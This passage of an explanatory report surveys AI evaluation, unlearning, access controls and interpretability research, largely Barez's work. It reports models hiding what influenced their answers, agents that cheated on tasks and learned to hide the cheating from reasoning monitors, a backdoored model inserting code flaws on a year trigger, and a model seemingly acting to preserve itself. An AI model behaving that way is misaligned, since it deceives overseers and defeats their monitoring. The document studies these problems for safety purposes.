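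All of these proposals need good measurements. Osborne and Barez argued for better ones in *Flying blind into the AI age* in September 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* describes similar weaknesses found in a review of 445 AI benchmarks, many of which rested on unclear definitions or weak analysis. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can clearly confirm or refute. She worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it.

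Cotra is mainly concerned with the risk that humans lose control of AI, which is especially hard to measure. Claims about removal could be more precise, because a developer can state in advance what is in the forget set, which attacks testers may use and how much fine-tuning the model should withstand. An outside team can then try to disprove the claim.

### Restricting access instead

A company can also leave the dangerous knowledge in place and control who uses it. For example, it could offer the same underlying model as two products. One is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. The other has fewer restrictions, and only organisations that work in those fields can apply to use it.

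This deals with the dual-use problem more directly than unlearning does. A security team could get help testing its repair to the password program, while an anonymous user who asked the same question might be refused. The company would need to show that its safeguards withstand determined users and that it gives the less restricted version to the right people, but not that the capability is gone.

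Such a claim needs continuing evidence too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse (2025)* sketches how a developer might provide it. The developer estimates the risk before release and withholds the model if the estimate is above a set threshold. After release, testers keep looking for ways around the safeguards, and the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

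Access restrictions and other safeguards around a model stop working if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. Durable removal of the capability would be most valuable in those cases, but that is also when it is hardest to achieve.

### Influence on policy

Before the survey appeared, policymakers had already encountered the idea that unlearning can remove dangerous capabilities. Cooper and colleagues quote an international scientific report, written for the AI Seoul Summit, that said machine unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including some that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The survey and the paper by Cooper and colleagues both give reasons to treat that statement cautiously.

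It is harder to show that their criticism has changed policy. The Future of Privacy Forum meeting put the argument in front of regulators, but its summary records a discussion but no decision, and does not name Barez among the experts. The TSG Lab lists the 2025 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* among its publications, which suggests that the lab helped set research priorities, though not that it helped make rules. Researchers from the Oxford Martin School also briefed members of the UK Parliament in July 2026. The briefing was about Britain's access to the most advanced AI systems, according to the school's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

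The survey calls for verification methods that match regulatory requirements, and the blog post proposes continuous certification. These are still recommendations, and none of these documents identifies a law or technical standard that has adopted them.

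## How far looking inside a model can verify what it does

The simplest way for officials to try to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, the **chain of thought**, may not be the accurate record an inspector would want. A model reviewing the password program might write that it looked for places where the program copies text, found no limit on the length, and concluded that the program was unsafe. It may have followed those steps, or it may have recognised a textbook example at once and written the steps because explanations usually have them.

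In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a model's chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They call a chain of thought faithful if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and nothing important to the answer is missing.

### Written reasoning and actual computation

Their evidence comes from other teams' experiments. In one, researchers arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern, and wrote detailed arguments for whatever answer they had picked.

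In another experiment, researchers included a suggested answer in the question. Given a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4, a model invented arithmetic that ended in 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A separate study found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's specialised training in reasoning. That training seems to help, but the two figures for R1 suggest that the rate depends heavily on how researchers run the test.

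Models also reach right answers when their stated reasoning is wrong. One wrote that a triangle's hypotenuse was 16, then used the correct value, 13, without comment. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near those two. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

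Barez and colleagues suggest that the transformer design partly explains why a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. Many components work at once, and several routes may lead to the same answer, but written reasoning goes one step at a time and can describe only some of this. For example, a model may have memorised √144 and also be able to calculate it, so it can still answer 12 after a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. The explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from small models.

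The experiments above used models that are now old. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) ran over 9,000 newer tests with hints and also concludes that models systematically underreport what influenced their answers.

To see how common the mistake is, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and had GPT-4o sort them. In 244, researchers presented the reasoning text as making their own system interpretable. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous driving (17 of 27). These counts are rough, because GPT-4o received only a few excerpts from each paper and its instructions began by stating that chain of thought is not interpretable, which may have biased its sorting. When Barez and colleagues sorted 100 of the papers by hand, their results matched GPT-4o's on 83.

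They propose three ways to test whether a written step affects the answer. Testers who see only a model's text can delete or reword the step and check whether the answer changes. Developers can train a second model to distinguish the reasoning a model used from plausible substitutes. Researchers with access to the activations can alter those connected with the step and measure the effect. But even if a step passes all three tests, the text may omit something else that affected the answer. And when testers reword a step, the answer may change simply because the new text is unlike the model's training data.

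### The case for reading it anyway

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Any short text about a vast parallel computation has to leave things out. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Part of this dispute is over the definition of faithfulness, which for Barez and colleagues includes completeness. In practice, whether the omission matters depends on what the reader needs the text for. A doctor checking a diagnosis against medical knowledge may not care how the model first arrived at it, but an official looking for hidden influences on a model would need the text to include them.

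A stronger argument for reading the text is that a model receives each token it writes as input for the next, so written steps can be part of the computation. On a task too hard to do in one go, the model may need to write down a plan, which a monitor can read. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents revealed in their written reasoning that they were cheating on their tasks. When the developers also rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the agents learned to cheat without writing about it.

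An official who finds a harmful plan in a model's written reasoning has learned something important. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model has no such plan, particularly if the developer rewarded the model during training for how its reasoning looks.

### Describing single neurons

The alternative is to look at the activations. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) describes an early tool from Barez's group that takes one neuron and examples of text that activate it, and produces a diagram of the patterns the neuron responds to. *N2G* (2023), an earlier paper on the tool, shows a neuron that responds to the word "except" when certain other words come before it.

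Researchers can test such a diagram by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text and comparing the predictions with the real values. This is a better test than whether a description sounds right. But even an accurate diagram shows only when the neuron is active, not how it affects the model's answer.

Describing neurons is useful only if each has a job that can be described. Barez's January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, takes the standard view that neurons often mix concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Other researchers responded to his essay with praise and scepticism. Anthropic's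 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

The agenda's statement may therefore be too pessimistic, though the findings don't fully contradict it. A neuron could respond to memory errors in one text and to French cooking in another without ever contributing both concepts at once. Even if every neuron had only one function, many neurons could share the same function.

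### Autoencoders and probes

**Sparse autoencoders**, the tools that PISCES relies on, are the best-known response to the mixing problem. They take a layer's activations and rebuild them as a sum of learned patterns, d, each multiplied by a strength, f:

rebuilt activations = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

A typical autoencoder learns by minimising

(distance between real and rebuilt activations)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

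The second term penalises using many patterns at once, so most strengths end up at zero. Researchers then compare the texts that activate a pattern, or feature, and try to name the feature based on what those texts have in common.

A **probe** is much simpler. Researchers choose a property in advance, collect examples with and without it, and train a small classifier to tell them apart from the activations, a:

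score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + constant

A positive score means yes. Unlike a probe, which detects only the concept its trainers chose, the autoencoder may find concepts nobody thought to look for.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr, Barez and a fourth colleague compared how well sparse autoencoder features and probes detect whether a model recognises that it can answer a question. They used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, which other researchers had trained on Google's Gemma 2 model. With 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable, they searched for the single features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and trained probes on the same questions. On new questions of the same type, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%.

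They then tested both methods on other types of question. One set asked for the age of a person named in a passage, who was either famous, like the actor Gerard Butler, or unknown. Another gave the values of two letters and asked for a calculation, which was sometimes impossible because it included a third letter with no given value. Both methods did well on the calculations when applied to a late layer of the model. A few features did fairly well on the questions about age, but the probe did badly. The features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

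The autoencoder did contain features that worked for the difficult sets, but the usual search hadn't picked them out. Combining several features improved results on the original type of question but did not beat the best single feature on the others. The study covers one family of models and one concept, so it doesn't show that either method always fails to transfer. It does give officials a reason to ask what examples a developer used, since a probe for weapons knowledge that works on textbook questions might miss the same knowledge in a conversation about laboratory equipment.

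Probes can still work very well when researchers know what they are looking for. Barez and colleagues describe one such case in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the large survey of November 2026. In an experiment Barez co-authored, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A later study found that, given one prompt that triggered the behaviour and one that did not, a probe would give the triggering prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time.

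The researchers knew the behaviour was there because they had planted it. An inspector examining a commercial model would have to guess what to probe for. Detecting the trigger also did not remove the behaviour.

### Tracing one answer

A regulator investigating an accident may want to know why a model gave one particular answer. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) take a single question and look for a small **circuit**, a subset of the model's connections, that produces nearly the same answer. Each connection carries the output of one attention head or MLP step to a later one. They ran most of their tests on a small Llama model with about a billion parameters and 386,713 connections.

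They first write a second version of the question without the information needed to answer it. They estimate how much the answer would change if each connection carried the activations from this altered question, keep the connections with the largest effects, and check how well those reproduce the original result. Their measure, which never goes below zero, is

faithfulness = 1 − |full model's score − circuit's score| ÷ |full model's score − its score on the altered question|

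For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. Suppose the full model scores 0.8 on a medical question and 0.2 when the symptoms are missing. A circuit that scores 0.5 recovers half of that 0.6 difference, so its faithfulness is 0.5.

Ranking the connections on a single question works poorly because small errors in the ranking add up. Wu and Barez therefore have another model paraphrase the question nine times, build a circuit from each version, and keep the one that scores best on the original question. On MMLU questions, circuits with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, reached an average faithfulness of about 0.6. The ordinary method needed about 200,000 connections to match that.

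This is a large improvement, and it suggests that one answer may depend mostly on a small part of the network. But a faithfulness of 0.6 leaves much unexplained, and an inspector might care most about the missing part. The best of ten circuits could also have given the right score by chance. Wu and Barez checked this on one question for GPT-2 Small, using circuits of 500 connections. All the circuits shared 66 connections, which suggests a common core. But most of each circuit was not common to all of them, so two auditors could produce rather different accounts of the same answer.

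The faithfulness score seems to track something useful. On 32 sentences where GPT-2 Small strongly favoured the stereotypical pronoun, the researchers switched off gender-related autoencoder features found through the best and worst circuits. Switching off features found through the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.011 for the worst. The bias started at 0.542, so even the larger reduction removed only a small part of it.

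### The doctor who questions a diagnosis

A list of connections inside a model is no use to a doctor and little use to a regulator. In the January 2026 agenda, Barez proposes a system that would do the technical work automatically and let an expert ask questions in ordinary language. In one of the agenda's main examples, a family doctor asks an AI system whether a 72-year-old patient should have surgery. The AI recommends against it, and the doctor asks why.

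1. **Hypothesis.** An AI agent lists possible reasons. Perhaps the patient's age counted directly against surgery, or perhaps it raised a more general estimate of risk.
2. **Localisation.** The agent uses tools such as query circuits and autoencoders to find the components involved, and switches them off to see whether the recommendation changes.
3. **Test.** It tries invented patients who separate the hypotheses, such as a young person with many risk factors and an old person with few. A component that responds only to the young patient probably represents risk and not age.
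4. **Explanation.** The doctor learns, in medical terms, that age weighed heavily and the patient's strong vital signs weighed little.
5. **Correction.** The doctor objects that age has too much influence. The agent tries several edits, which might include concept erasure, on separate test cases and presents the best for approval. The approved edit changes the model's weights permanently.
6. **Verification.** The agent checks that the fault is gone, that other abilities remain, and that the model has not started using date of birth instead.

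The main measure of success is whether experts catch more errors with these explanations than with no explanation or with the model's own chain of thought. Barez would also measure how quickly they catch errors and how often they reject correct answers. The test is demanding and sensible because a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis counts as a failure.

The agenda proposes this system but reports no results for it. No later title on AIGI's publication list, which runs to November 2026, mentions a trial of the whole system.

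Permanent correction is the riskiest part of the plan. An edit that helps one patient could harm the next, and tests for side effects find only the kinds of harm that testers thought to include. Barez acknowledges that permanent changes can compound, but he rates the proposed edits as highly robust, arguing that no prompt can restore an ability once its components are gone. His work with Gur-Arieh and colleagues gives reason to doubt that rating, since retraining brought back much of what PISCES had erased.

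Another example in the agenda shows how an expert's correction could go wrong. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. Barez considers jet lag more probable and proposes strengthening that association. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which is an emergency. Permanently editing the model to favour jet lag could make it more dangerous for later patients, even if the system made the edit exactly as requested.

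The explanations also depend on an **investigator model**, a language model that reads the first model's activations and answers questions about them. Developers would train it on cases where they know the right answer, for instance by telling the first model to speak as Harry Potter and teaching the investigator to recognise this. Barez says users can trust it only for the kinds of concept it was trained on. If nobody had trained it on a particular way of making a toxin, its failure to report that the first model knew the method would be little evidence that the model didn't.

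Using the same investigator to guide a correction and to check it creates a further problem. The system can adjust the first model's weights until the investigator stops reporting that age affects the decision, but the edit may have hidden the signal from that investigator without removing it. The plan also includes tests on new patients, which would catch some of these cases, though an independent auditor would want a different investigator as well.

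### How much to expect from interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's dangerous tendencies before release. He fears that models will become extremely powerful before the scan is ready. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

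Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the following month with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that a model's behaviour comes from so many interacting parts that there may be no explanation short enough for a person to understand. They would rather study large patterns of activation, and use them to influence behaviour, than reconstruct the mechanism piece by piece.

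A team at Google DeepMind has moved partly in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on practical safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda mentioned a model that appeared to be acting to preserve itself. His team investigated and found that it was just confused.

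This work is valuable, and it did not require a complete account of the model. But the officials in the opening case want to know that no dangerous knowledge remains anywhere in the model. They would need something close to the full account that Amodei hopes for and that Hendrycks and Hiscott think may be impossible. The pragmatic approach could help them investigate a suspicious answer or monitor for a known danger, but it would not let them rule out all hidden dangerous knowledge.

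Barez and colleagues do not take sides between these programmes in their November 2026 survey. Its 27 authors include Trager, Bengio and researchers from several universities and companies, with Barez and Tung-Yu Wu as the core contributors. The group concludes that a common assumption, that understanding how models work makes them safer, is largely untested. They see better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing need, since researchers often accept an interpretation because it seems plausible.

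They also separate two claims that a developer might easily confuse. If changing a component changes the model's behaviour, that shows the component matters, but it is much weaker evidence that the researchers have identified the whole mechanism.
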